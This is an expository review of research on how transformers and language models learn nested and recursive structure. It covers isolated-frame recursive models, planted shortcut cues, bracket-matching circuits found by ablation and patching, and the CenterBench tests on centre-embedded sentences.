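
### Two views of the same execution

The task is to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A program carries out the evaluation and records it as a trace, simplified here:

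```
add(square(double(2)), 1)
    x = call square(double(2))
        x = call double(2)
            x = 2, return 4
        return 6
    y = 1, return 7
```

The real trace is a single unindented line of tokens. Two networks learn to write it, but they read different parts of it. The whole-trace network reads everything up to the current token, as a language model does with a chain of thought. The isolated network reads only the current frame, which contains the subproblem it is solving and any answers that have come back from its own calls:

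| Step | The isolated network reads | It writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | x = call square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | x = call double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | x = 2, return 4 |
| 4 | square(double(2)), x = 4 | return 6 |
| 5 | add(square(double(2)), 1), x = 6 | y = 1, return 7 |

When the whole-trace network writes the final 7, the 4 from step 3 is still in its input. The isolated network no longer has the 4, because the outermost frame received only the 6. It could in principle recompute double(2) from the written expression, but only without writing any steps.

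A separate program keeps the stack for the isolated network, opening a new frame at each call and passing the answer back at each return. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) introduced this arrangement to carry out long computations with a short context. The later study examines whether it also affects what a network learns.

Some functions in the task call themselves. For example, accum_sum(n, acc) adds n to a running total and calls itself with n − 1 until n reaches 0. The written expressions are nested at most 3 deep, but evaluating functions like this can open many more calls. Depth in this study therefore means the number of open calls rather than the nesting in the written expression.

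### Why the shortest rule can be wrong

In principle, the whole-trace network could learn to ignore everything outside the current frame and so do as well as a network that sees only that frame. Yang and colleagues prove that a whole-trace transformer can reproduce any rule that a transformer applies to isolated frames, using a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Their construction assumes an idealised form of attention. It counts calls and returns to identify the tokens in the current frame, much as Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction uses nesting depth to find the last open bracket.

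They compare the two ways of learning through minimum description length, the principle that a learner should choose the shortest rule that fits its data. The length of a rule is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some fixed code. At most 2ᵏ rules have a length of k bits or less, so if one of them fits a large number of random examples, it is unlikely to do so by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule of k bits that fits n training examples has an error rate on new examples from the same source of at most

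(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.7%. If the whole-trace version of the same rule takes 2,000 bits, the limit rises only to 1.4%. The whole-trace network should therefore do nearly as well when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In the experiments, the isolated network learned from fewer expressions, but the whole-trace network also became almost perfect once it had enough of them.

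The bound does not apply to examples from a different source, where the shortest rule may fail. Suppose the task is to accept strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 and 000111. If 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it, these are brackets nested directly inside one another. The training data contain every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 are correct. A rule that accepts only those two strings fits the data perfectly. It can also be shorter than a rule that compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, in which case the learner will choose it and wrongly reject 000111.

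Training on every string of up to 100 symbols should fix this particular problem, because the list of accepted strings would grow to 50 entries while the counting rule would stay the same length. But a larger training set does not help when a short, incorrect rule fits all of it.

### A familiar subproblem in new surroundings

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on whole-trace rules that fit the training data. If such a rule is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the current frame, it must answer at least one subproblem from the data correctly inside its original trace but wrongly on its own.

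If the rule gave the same answer to every training subproblem with or without its surroundings, it would still fit all the training data when applied to the frames alone. It would then be a frame-only rule shorter than the shortest frame-only rule that fits, which is impossible. So the rule must change its answer on at least one training subproblem when the surroundings are removed, and since the original answer was correct, the new one is wrong.

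This kind of failure can occur without greater depth or an unfamiliar subproblem. But the theorem guarantees only one failure and does not estimate how often failures occur. It also depends on a difference in length that the study does not measure in its trained networks, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to find the shortest rule. Nor is the difference in length necessary, since Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the learner picks a rule that depends on the surroundings even though a frame-only rule is shorter.

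The same argument suggests that including every subproblem on its own in the training data could partly fix the problem. A whole-trace rule that fits those examples also works as a frame-only rule, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest frame-only rule. The learner might still choose a rule that fails when the subproblem appears in another trace.

### Longer traces and deeper stacks

Both networks have six layers and roughly 10.65 million parameters. For the length test, Yang and colleagues trained them on expressions whose traces had at most 595 tokens, then tested them on longer ones:

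| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Isolated network | Whole-trace network |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On traces more than twice as long as those in training, the whole-trace network was about as accurate as guessing a digit at random. Its codes for the later positions were untrained, which is a simpler explanation for the drop than a cue-based shortcut, so the drop is not evidence that the network had learned one. The same is true of Zhiyuan He's GPT-2 networks.

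The isolated network largely avoids this problem because its frames stay short even when the whole trace is long. The longest frame in its training data had 115 tokens. Longer frames mattered only in the last row of the table, where leaving them out raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%. Occasional mistakes within the trace could account for the remaining wrong answers. If every mistake spoils the answer, one in about 18,000 tokens is enough to reduce accuracy to 85% on a trace of 3,000 tokens.

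In the depth test, the training expressions had at most ten levels of open calls, while the test expressions went to 22 levels and beyond. The whole-trace network became steadily less accurate as the stack grew deeper, while the isolated network stayed accurate. But each extra call also lengthens the trace, and the test did not hold length constant, so it does not show how much of the whole-trace network's decline came from depth itself.

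In both tests, most frames resembled those in training even when the full execution did not. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) make a similar argument for splitting a task across several calls to a language model.

### Six planted cues

To find out what rule the whole-trace network learns, Yang and colleagues planted a cue in the training traces. The cue always agreed with the correct answer during training, but they broke this link in the test expressions. They then measured how often the network's answer matched the cue and called this the shortcut rate.

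In the first test, every expression has the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is an expression that calls itself. For example, Z could be accum_sum(2, 0), which adds 2 and 1 to get 3. Squaring 3 gives 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which becomes 1. In training, the experimenters choose Y so that the final answer equals the value of Z. Here Y is 2, because 1 + 2 = 3. The network can therefore get the right answer either by adding or by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace.

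If the test expression has Y = 5 instead, the correct answer is 6, but a network that copies will still answer 3. The isolated network cannot copy the 3 because the outermost frame receives only the 1, which could have come from a Z of 1, 3, 7 or 9.

The whole-trace network answered only 7.0% of the test expressions correctly, and 92.7% of its answers matched the cue. The other five tests used different cues. In the table below, "linked" means new expressions where the cue still agrees with the answer, and "broken" means new expressions where it does not. Each sum is reduced to its last digit.

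| Cue | Isolated, linked | Whole-trace, linked | Isolated, broken | Whole-trace, broken | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of Z | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number used in a call whose result the expression discards | 90.3% | 99.7% | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| The sum of the first three numbers returned inside Z | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| The sum of the last three numbers returned inside Z | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
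| The sum of the positions where a call inside Z returned 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

Each figure comes from 300 expressions, so chance could explain a difference of a few percentage points but not a gap of 80 points or more.

This is much better evidence of a cue-based shortcut than the collapse on long traces. The experimenters knew which wrong answer the shortcut would give before they ran the test, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the successor network's rule first. Untrained position codes also probably don't explain the errors, because the tests changed the link between cue and answer rather than making the traces longer. In the first test, nearly all of the network's errors matched the cue, compared with the roughly one in nine expected if its wrong digits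 had been random.

The match was weaker for two of the cues, the sum of the last three numbers and the sum of positions. At least 15% of the answers in each of those tests were neither correct nor equal to the cue. The network may have learned only approximations of these cues.

The shortcut rate means something different in the even-or-odd test, where the only possible answers are true and false. The cue is always wrong in the test expressions, so every wrong answer matches it, and the shortcut rate equals the error rate. The evidence that the network followed the cue is that its accuracy fell to 9.7%, whereas a network that was merely confused should still get about half the answers right.

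The first test also gives some idea of where the error happens. A network that answers 3 in the example has the right value for Z, the recursive part of the expression. It apparently evaluated this hard part correctly and then skipped the final addition of two digits, so the shortcut replaced only one step of the recursive procedure.

The shortcut rate does not fully establish how the network reached its answer, though. In the five tests with digits, the cue depends on a part of the expression that the experimenters did not change, so the network could have learned to associate that part directly with an answer, ignoring both Y and the intermediate values. This is less likely because the isolated network can read the same expression, yet it mostly gave the correct answer. Changing the 3 in the trace to another digit would test this more directly, similar to Zhang and colleagues' edits to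 the successor network's output.

It is also doubtful that minimum description length explains every choice of rule. The correct last step in several of these tests is to add two digits, which seems simpler than finding every 0 that a call returned and adding up their positions. The whole-trace network still matched that cue in 69.7% of its answers. The experiment shows that the network preferred the cue, but showing that it did so because the cue was simpler would require a measure of how long each rule is for a transformer.

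The isolated network's accuracy also fell in the first test, from 100% to 87.3%. One possible reason is that the final addition involves only ten different pairs of numbers in training, one for each value of Z. Changing Y allows up to 40 pairs, so the network has to apply what it learned about addition elsewhere in the training data.

### Imperfect cues and cues inside the frame

The planted cues were right in every training example. The cue-based rule and the intended rule therefore both fit the training data perfectly, and the tests show only which of the two the whole-trace network learned. Cues in ordinary text and code usually have exceptions, and training on each exception pushes a network somewhat toward the intended rule. Yang and colleagues did not test cues that were right only 90% or 99% of the time.

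The experiments also did not measure how common such cues are in natural data. Six-layer networks trained from scratch on one artificial task are a poor basis for estimating how often large language models rely on such cues. The results do show that a network can learn a cue-based shortcut even when its training data include every step of the correct procedure.

Isolating subproblems removes only the cues outside the current frame. Yang and colleagues excluded some versions of the first test because a number in the outermost frame revealed the exact value of Z, so the isolated network could learn the same shortcut. They excluded another kind of test because the outermost frame did not contain enough information to determine which returned value was the answer, so the isolated network could fail even without a misleading cue.

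These exclusions make sense in an experiment about cues that only one network can read. But they also make the six tests unusually favourable to isolation, so the gaps of 80 to 99 percentage points don't show how much isolation would help on other tasks.

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) reports a similarly large effect in a different setting. Marincat trained sixty systems, each with four modules that shared a frozen language model and communicated through learned vectors. Preventing modules from reading one another's evidence raised accuracy by a median of about 85 percentage points on unfamiliar combinations of two operations and 86 on combinations of three. Marincat set the success criteria before running the experiment, but the reason for the improvement remains unclear. Seven systems generalised fully when neutral filler replaced the other modules' evidence,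 and tests of whether they divided the task as intended were inconclusive.

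## Circuits for brackets and nested Boolean expressions

Experimenters can plant a cue in artificial training data and test whether a network follows it. Nobody chooses the cues in ordinary text and code, so researchers have to look inside a trained language model to find the rule it uses for nested input. They usually look for a circuit, the subset of attention heads and neurons that causes a given behaviour.

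### How ablation and patching identify a circuit

Every attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can change one while leaving the others in place.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching, which Li and colleagues used on shuffles and Zhang and colleagues used on tree traversal, replaces it with activity from another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that patching can work in either direction between a clean run and a corrupted one. The clean prompt might be `print(str(454`, which needs two closing parentheses, and the corrupted prompt `print(str(str(454`, which needs three. Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into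 the clean run tests whether the model needs that head's normal output to answer correctly. Copying in the other direction tests whether the normal output is enough to restore the correct answer.

A proposed circuit should still do the task when everything outside it is ablated, and the model should fail at the task when only the circuit is ablated.

The choice of intervention affects what a researcher finds. Patching activity from one prompt into another can miss any component that behaves the same way on both. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that if both prompts use the same variable name, for instance, patching will not reveal the components that copy the name. For this reason, they replaced activity with its average, though they accept that this is a weaker test than substituting values from random inputs.

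### An average in place of a counter

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

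One task was to finish a Python list. A flat list such as `[4, 7, 2` needs `]`, while a nested list such as `[[4, 7], [2, 5` needs `]]`. The circuit chooses between them in three steps:

1. The vector for each `[` token marks it as an opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 gives every token so far the same weight, so its output is the average of these marks. Gao and colleagues call this the list depth.
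3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, it writes a signal for `]]`. Below it, the head writes almost nothing and the model answers `]`.

The threshold comes from an "attention sink", a learned constant s in the formula for attention weights. Token j receives the weight

exp(q · kⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the tokens so far. The query q grows with the list-depth signal. When the signal is small, exp(s) dominates the denominator and all the tokens together receive almost no weight.

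The signal is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. No step in the published circuit subtracts brackets that have already closed, so it measures how densely opening brackets occur rather than how many are open. An invented threshold of 0.08 shows where this goes wrong:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
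| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Making a nested list very long made the full model, not just the extracted circuit, answer `]`, and this error varied with the strength of the list-depth signal. Putting an unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`.

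This is a cue-based shortcut, and the evidence for it is unusually good. Mere confusion over long or odd inputs would not explain why the model makes one particular error on long lists and the opposite error after a stray bracket. The long-list error is an instance of the weakness Hahn identified in even averages over long inputs. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction also starts from an average, but it avoids this error by taking closing brackets into account and recovering the exact depth.

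Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same average, but these failures are weaker evidence because many other rules would also do worse on long inputs.

The three-step circuit is also a simplification. Heads in layer 3 largely repeat the work of the layer-2 head, so Gao and colleagues removed them by hand and rescaled the remaining signal to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the account. The task has only two depths, which one threshold can separate, so it does not show what the model would do with a third.

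### Sound and faulty mechanisms

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven ordinary pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a comment asking for a number to be printed, followed by unfinished code such as `print(str(str(454`. The models' vocabularies have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the model had to choose the correct token from these four.

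All seven models were at least 99% accurate when the code needed one or two closing parentheses. With more, their accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

To find out why, Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and neuron separately into scores for the four closing tokens and checked whether the correct token scored highest. They called a component's mechanism "sound" if the correct token scored highest on at least 70% of prompts for more than one of the four token types, and they called unreliable mechanisms "faulty".

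Most of the components that reached 70% did so for only one token type. This is easy, because a head that always favours a single `)` is right whenever the code needs one and wrong otherwise. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% for one type, six for two types and one for all four. The last was almost perfect, better than the whole model's average of 96%. It attended mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis was still open.

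Many neurons could not raise the score of the correct token without also raising that of a wrong one. One CodeLlama neuron raised the score of `)` when the code needed one closing parenthesis. When the code needed four, it raised the scores of both the three- and four-parenthesis tokens, so the correct choice depended on other components. This resembles the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic, in which many unreliable contributions add up to an answer.

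Rai and colleagues then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to around 100% for three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four types, except GPT-2 Small when four parentheses were needed. Strengthening the top 20 heads in the three largest models did little or no harm to their performance on HumanEval, a general programming test.

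The steering used the same heads for every prompt, and the models still did almost perfectly when the code needed only one or two parentheses. A general push towards longer tokens would have spoiled those answers. The models that failed must therefore have contained the information needed for the right answer, so too few layers did not cause their failures at four levels. A depth limit in a model's answers can come from how it combines its components' outputs.

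The experiment provides less evidence about whether the "sound" mechanisms follow a sound rule. Every prompt came from the same template, so the number of closing parentheses needed always equalled the number of opening ones, and the prompt got longer with each level. A head could score perfectly by counting the word `str` or by recognising four familiar strings. A prompt such as `print(str(4) + str(7` would be a better test, because it contains three opening parentheses but needs only two more closing ones. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit of steering.

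### A stack-like state in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia-1B, an open model trained on text and code, on strings with up to four types of bracket. A counter cannot solve this task, though it would be enough for the last two studies, which each used a single bracket type. Ji, Wang and Sun were mainly studying a geometric way to measure how components develop during training, and they needed a known circuit for comparison.

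Ji and colleagues ablated each of the model's 144 heads and feed-forward blocks, then used probes and patching to assign roles to 26 of them:

| Stage | Components | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in the first layer | Identify the current bracket |
| 2 | 8 in the next five layers | Update the record of open brackets |
| 3 | 5 heads in later layers | Read the type of the innermost open bracket |
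| 4 | 1 feed-forward block | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | 3 feed-forward blocks near the end | Adjust the final prediction |

The evidence for a stack comes from the second stage. Ji and colleagues modelled part of the running vector as a sum over the open brackets:

h = b + Σᵢ (oᵢ + eᵢ,ₜ₍ᵢ₎).

Here b is a constant, oᵢ indicates that place i on the stack is occupied, and eᵢ,ₜ₍ᵢ₎ encodes the type of bracket there. For six places and four types, this code takes up 24 dimensions. When Ji and colleagues removed those dimensions from the outputs of the eight second-stage components, accuracy in predicting closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

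The model therefore uses the information in those dimensions, which a simple counter could not supply. However, the random dimensions are a fairly weak control because they probably contain little information about brackets. A stricter control would remove dimensions that encode the types of recent brackets, whether or not they are still open. The experiment also does not show that the model adds and removes items one at a time, as a program with a stack would. The model could instead compute the stack's contents from all the earlier tokens in parallel.

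The 61.4% accuracy understates how well the model matches brackets. In a similar test, where it scored 59.5%, 77% of its errors came from predicting an opening bracket, which was usually also legal. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

But even the average score of 86% is compatible with a method that works only over short distances and has no deep stack. When both opening and closing are allowed, the generator opens a new bracket 45% of the time, so more than half of all closing brackets come straight after their partners. A rule that matched brackets with at most three completed pairs between them, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 85% of the time.

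The strings could nest up to 16 levels deep, but the evidence for a stack covers fewer levels. The code that Ji and colleagues removed covers only the six outermost places. In a separate test, probes for the bracket types in the four outermost places, applied to the model's fifth layer, had an accuracy of 79% for the outermost bracket and 61%, 57% and 50% for the next three. Guessing would give about 25%. Of the positions with any open bracket, only 22% had at least four open brackets.

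Ji and colleagues fit the code to brackets nested 1 to 15 levels deep, and the four types formed a similar geometric pattern at every level. But in brackets nested directly inside one another, the fifth open bracket is also the fifth bracket in the string, so the fit may partly reflect position. They also ran no intervention to test whether the model uses the code at those depths.

The circuit also contains components that make the correct answer less likely. For any one of the three blocks in the last stage, removing the part of its output that points towards particular closing brackets raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. This fits Rai and colleagues' finding that components in the same model can have opposing effects. The results are also compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, whose model only had to distinguish two depths with one type of bracket. Ji and colleagues did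 not show that the model uses this circuit for brackets in natural text or code, where it might rely on other cues.

### Added parentheses in phi-1.5

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) asked whether a model uses the same circuit across different versions of a task. One test gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, Boolean expressions with up to nine words and up to six levels of parentheses. Each prompt included three worked examples.

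Instead of choosing which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gave every connection a score:

importance = average error without the connection − average error with it.

Sun then ranked the connections for each group of expressions and measured how similar the rankings were. If the model uses the same components in the same way on two groups, their rankings should be similar.

Expressions containing only "not" and a truth value are a clean test because parentheses never change the answer. For example, `not not True` and `not (not (True))` are both true. The recursive rule gets both right, as does the exact shortcut of checking whether the number of "nots" is odd or even. Yet adding parentheses cut phi-1.5's performance by 40%, and Sun reports that it made the model reverse its predictions. The rankings of connections also differed significantly between expressions with and without parentheses.

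The drop in performance is good evidence that phi-1.5 was not reliably using either of those rules, but it does not show which rule the model used. Parentheses add tokens as well as levels of nesting, and they may make the expressions less like anything common in training.

The rankings themselves are harder to interpret. They also differed when Sun added parentheses to expressions containing "and" or "or", although the model's performance stayed about the same. Sun regards this difference as appropriate because parentheses can change the answer in such expressions. For example, `not (False and False)` is true, while `not False and False` is false. Whether a change in the circuit counts as a warning sign or as good behaviour therefore depends on what the researcher already knows about the task.

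### Whether different circuits imply different rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether circuits that look different do different things. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task. After seeing A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, the model has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied the tokens from rare to common.

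An automated method found 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and token group, by removing connections that barely affected the output. In the largest model, circuits from different groups shared on average only 37% of the connections found in either. From structure alone, one might conclude that the model processes rare and common words by different rules.

The functional tests suggested otherwise. For each group of tokens, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found only in that group's circuits to a core shared by all groups. These connections helped on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, adding the connections found in at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.

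Much of the apparent difference came from the search. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on new samples from the same token group, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three circuits. The circuits still performed almost equally well on one another's test data. If several routes through a model can do the same job, a small change in the examples can affect which route the search keeps.

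The tests could also detect a real difference in rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six networks that used separate components for the two rules, the same tests detected differences in structure and function.

This makes phi-1.5's rankings weaker evidence for separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether the differences in structure led to differences in function. Sun accepts that two circuits may carry out the same procedure, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is still preferable.

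Scoring connections one at a time can also underestimate components that back each other up. At one stage of Pythia-1B's training, Ji and colleagues found that removing the eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80 on their scale. The effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.078, so a ranking based on single removals would have made these heads look almost irrelevant.

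The copying task involves no nesting, so it cannot show that phi-1.5 uses one rule for all Boolean expressions. A more direct test would extract a circuit from expressions without parentheses and run it on the same expressions with parentheses added. If it did as well as a circuit extracted from the parenthesized expressions, the difference in structure would not be evidence of a different rule. This result would not show that the rule is reliable, since the list-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' model uses the same average on the short lists it closes correctly and the long ones it gets wrong.

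## Tests on nested sentences

Researchers who test language models on nested sentences have to separate grammar from meaning, because a reader can often work out who did what from the meanings of the words alone. This problem doesn't arise with strings of brackets, where the only clues to the structure are the symbols and their order.

### Centre embedding

In "The dog the cat chased ran", the clause "the cat chased" interrupts the main clause between its subject and its verb. Linguists call this centre embedding. The reader has to remember the dog until the verb "ran" arrives, and each further clause adds another noun to remember. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give a deeper example: "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". The verbs match the nouns in reverse order, so a stack can pair them:

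| Words read | Nouns waiting (latest at right) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the mouse, the cat, the dog | mouse, cat, dog | none |
| chased | mouse, cat | the dog chased the cat |
| bit | mouse | the cat bit the mouse |
| died | none | the mouse died |

A model could also find the right pairs by counting from both ends of the sentence, since the first noun goes with the last verb, the second noun with the second-last verb, and so on. This shortcut is exact at any depth, so perfect answers on such sentences would not show that a model had used recursion.

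A reader can interpret some nested sentences more easily by guessing from the meanings of the words, without using grammar. Someone who saw only the words "mouse", "cat", "dog", "chased", "bit" and "died", in any order, would probably guess correctly who did what. The same guesswork fails on "The dog the cat chased ran", because dogs usually chase cats, but here the cat chases the dog.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

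Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) used this difference to test models in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*. Their benchmark, CenterBench, has 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses. Each depth has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences.

GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences from lists of common animals, occupations and vehicles, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A program built the implausible ones by giving each noun a verb that suits the next noun in the sentence, and the last noun a verb that suits the first. For example, a horse and an elephant produce "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Sentences of equal depth therefore have the same grammatical pattern but different words.

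The benchmark asks six questions about every noun, 9,720 in total. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", they include:

| Difficulty | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What did the dog do? | barked |
| Easy | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
| Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
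| Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old. They also tested Claude and Gemini with reasoning switched on, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% on sentences with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six.

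Meaning mattered most on the easy questions. The next table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on plausible sentences than on implausible ones:

| Embedded clauses | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Claude, reasoning | Gemini, reasoning | DeepSeek, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | −1.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | −8.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
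| 4 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 20.7 |

When the models answer without reasoning, the gap grows quickly up to four clauses and then roughly levels off, though Gemini's shrinks again. Averaged over all the questions, the gap widens with every level, as Madhusudan and colleagues describe, but this is not true of each model on the easy questions.

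Their headline result is a median gap of 26.8 percentage points for Claude across all depths and question types. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which Claude's gap averages about 8 points over the easy, medium and hard questions.

The medium and hard questions show much smaller effects. Questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?" had a gap of only 1.8 points, averaged over the three models without reasoning. One possible reason is that word order usually reveals the answer. In these sentences, whoever was startled always performs the next verb, so a model can find "startled" and read off "barked" regardless of what the words mean.

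On questions about consequences, the models did slightly better on implausible sentences (20.4% correct) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar associations led the models to wrong answers. But Claude got only 44.5% of the hard questions right even for plausible sentences with a single embedded clause, so the questions and the exact answers they require probably account for much of the difficulty.

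### Why a widening gap points to meaning

If a model relied only on grammar, greater depth would lower its accuracy equally on both kinds of sentence. If it used meaning when it could no longer track the grammar, we would expect the accuracy gap between the two to grow with depth.

Suppose the model parses a sentence correctly with probability p and otherwise guesses from meaning. Such guesses are right with probability m in plausible sentences and u in implausible ones. The gap is then

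(1 − p) × (m − u).

With m at 80% and u at 20%, the gap is 6 points when the model parses 90% of sentences correctly and 30 points when it parses half correctly. But the gap can stop growing as sentences become more deeply nested, because having more nouns and verbs to choose from makes guessing from meaning less reliable.

This is a cue-based shortcut like those Yang and colleagues planted in their training traces, but here the cue comes from ordinary text. The evidence is weaker than theirs, partly because the two halves of CenterBench use different words. The implausible sentences contain many unusual multi-word verbs, and one ends with "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". The small gaps at one clause suggest that the verbs alone cause little trouble, but a row of them may be hard to separate. The hand-check of the scoring also covered only the plausible half, so scoring errors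 may have added a little to the gap.

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that it would be too difficult to find enough implausible actions for the same nouns. For some sentences, though, reversing the nouns would work. "The dog that the cat that the mouse chased bit died" uses the same words as Ziv and colleagues' example and is nested just as deeply, but it describes a mouse chasing a cat.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to nesting, which may be just one way of overloading a model. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models a second task alongside comprehension questions. When the correct answer was "yes", the extra task widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for every model, mainly by lowering accuracy on the implausible ones. The study concludes that some models under load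 rely on plausibility and the order of the main words, and neglect grammatical words.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning greatly raised accuracy. Claude's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 91.9% on easy questions about implausible six-clause sentences, and its gap stayed below 7 points at every depth. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the gap was small up to three clauses but grew at four, so reasoning seems to have moved the problem to deeper sentences without removing it.

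On the medium questions, reasoning sometimes created a gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences. With six clauses, Claude without reasoning scored 55.7% on plausible sentences and 57.4% on implausible ones. With reasoning, it scored 84.1% and 71.0%.

Madhusudan and colleagues also looked at the models' written reasoning. In one sentence, a bicycle orbits an ambulance and the ambulance cycles around a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around". Its reasoning shows that it preferred this verb because it made sense for a bicycle.

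That is the wrong answer a meaning-based cue predicts, but the design of the benchmark allows another explanation. Each noun takes a verb that suits the next noun, so the verb that would normally suit a noun usually comes right after the correct one. A model that counted one verb too far would therefore give the same wrong answer. Comparing how often models pick the verb after the correct one in plausible and implausible sentences could separate the two explanations, since miscounting should be about equally common in both.

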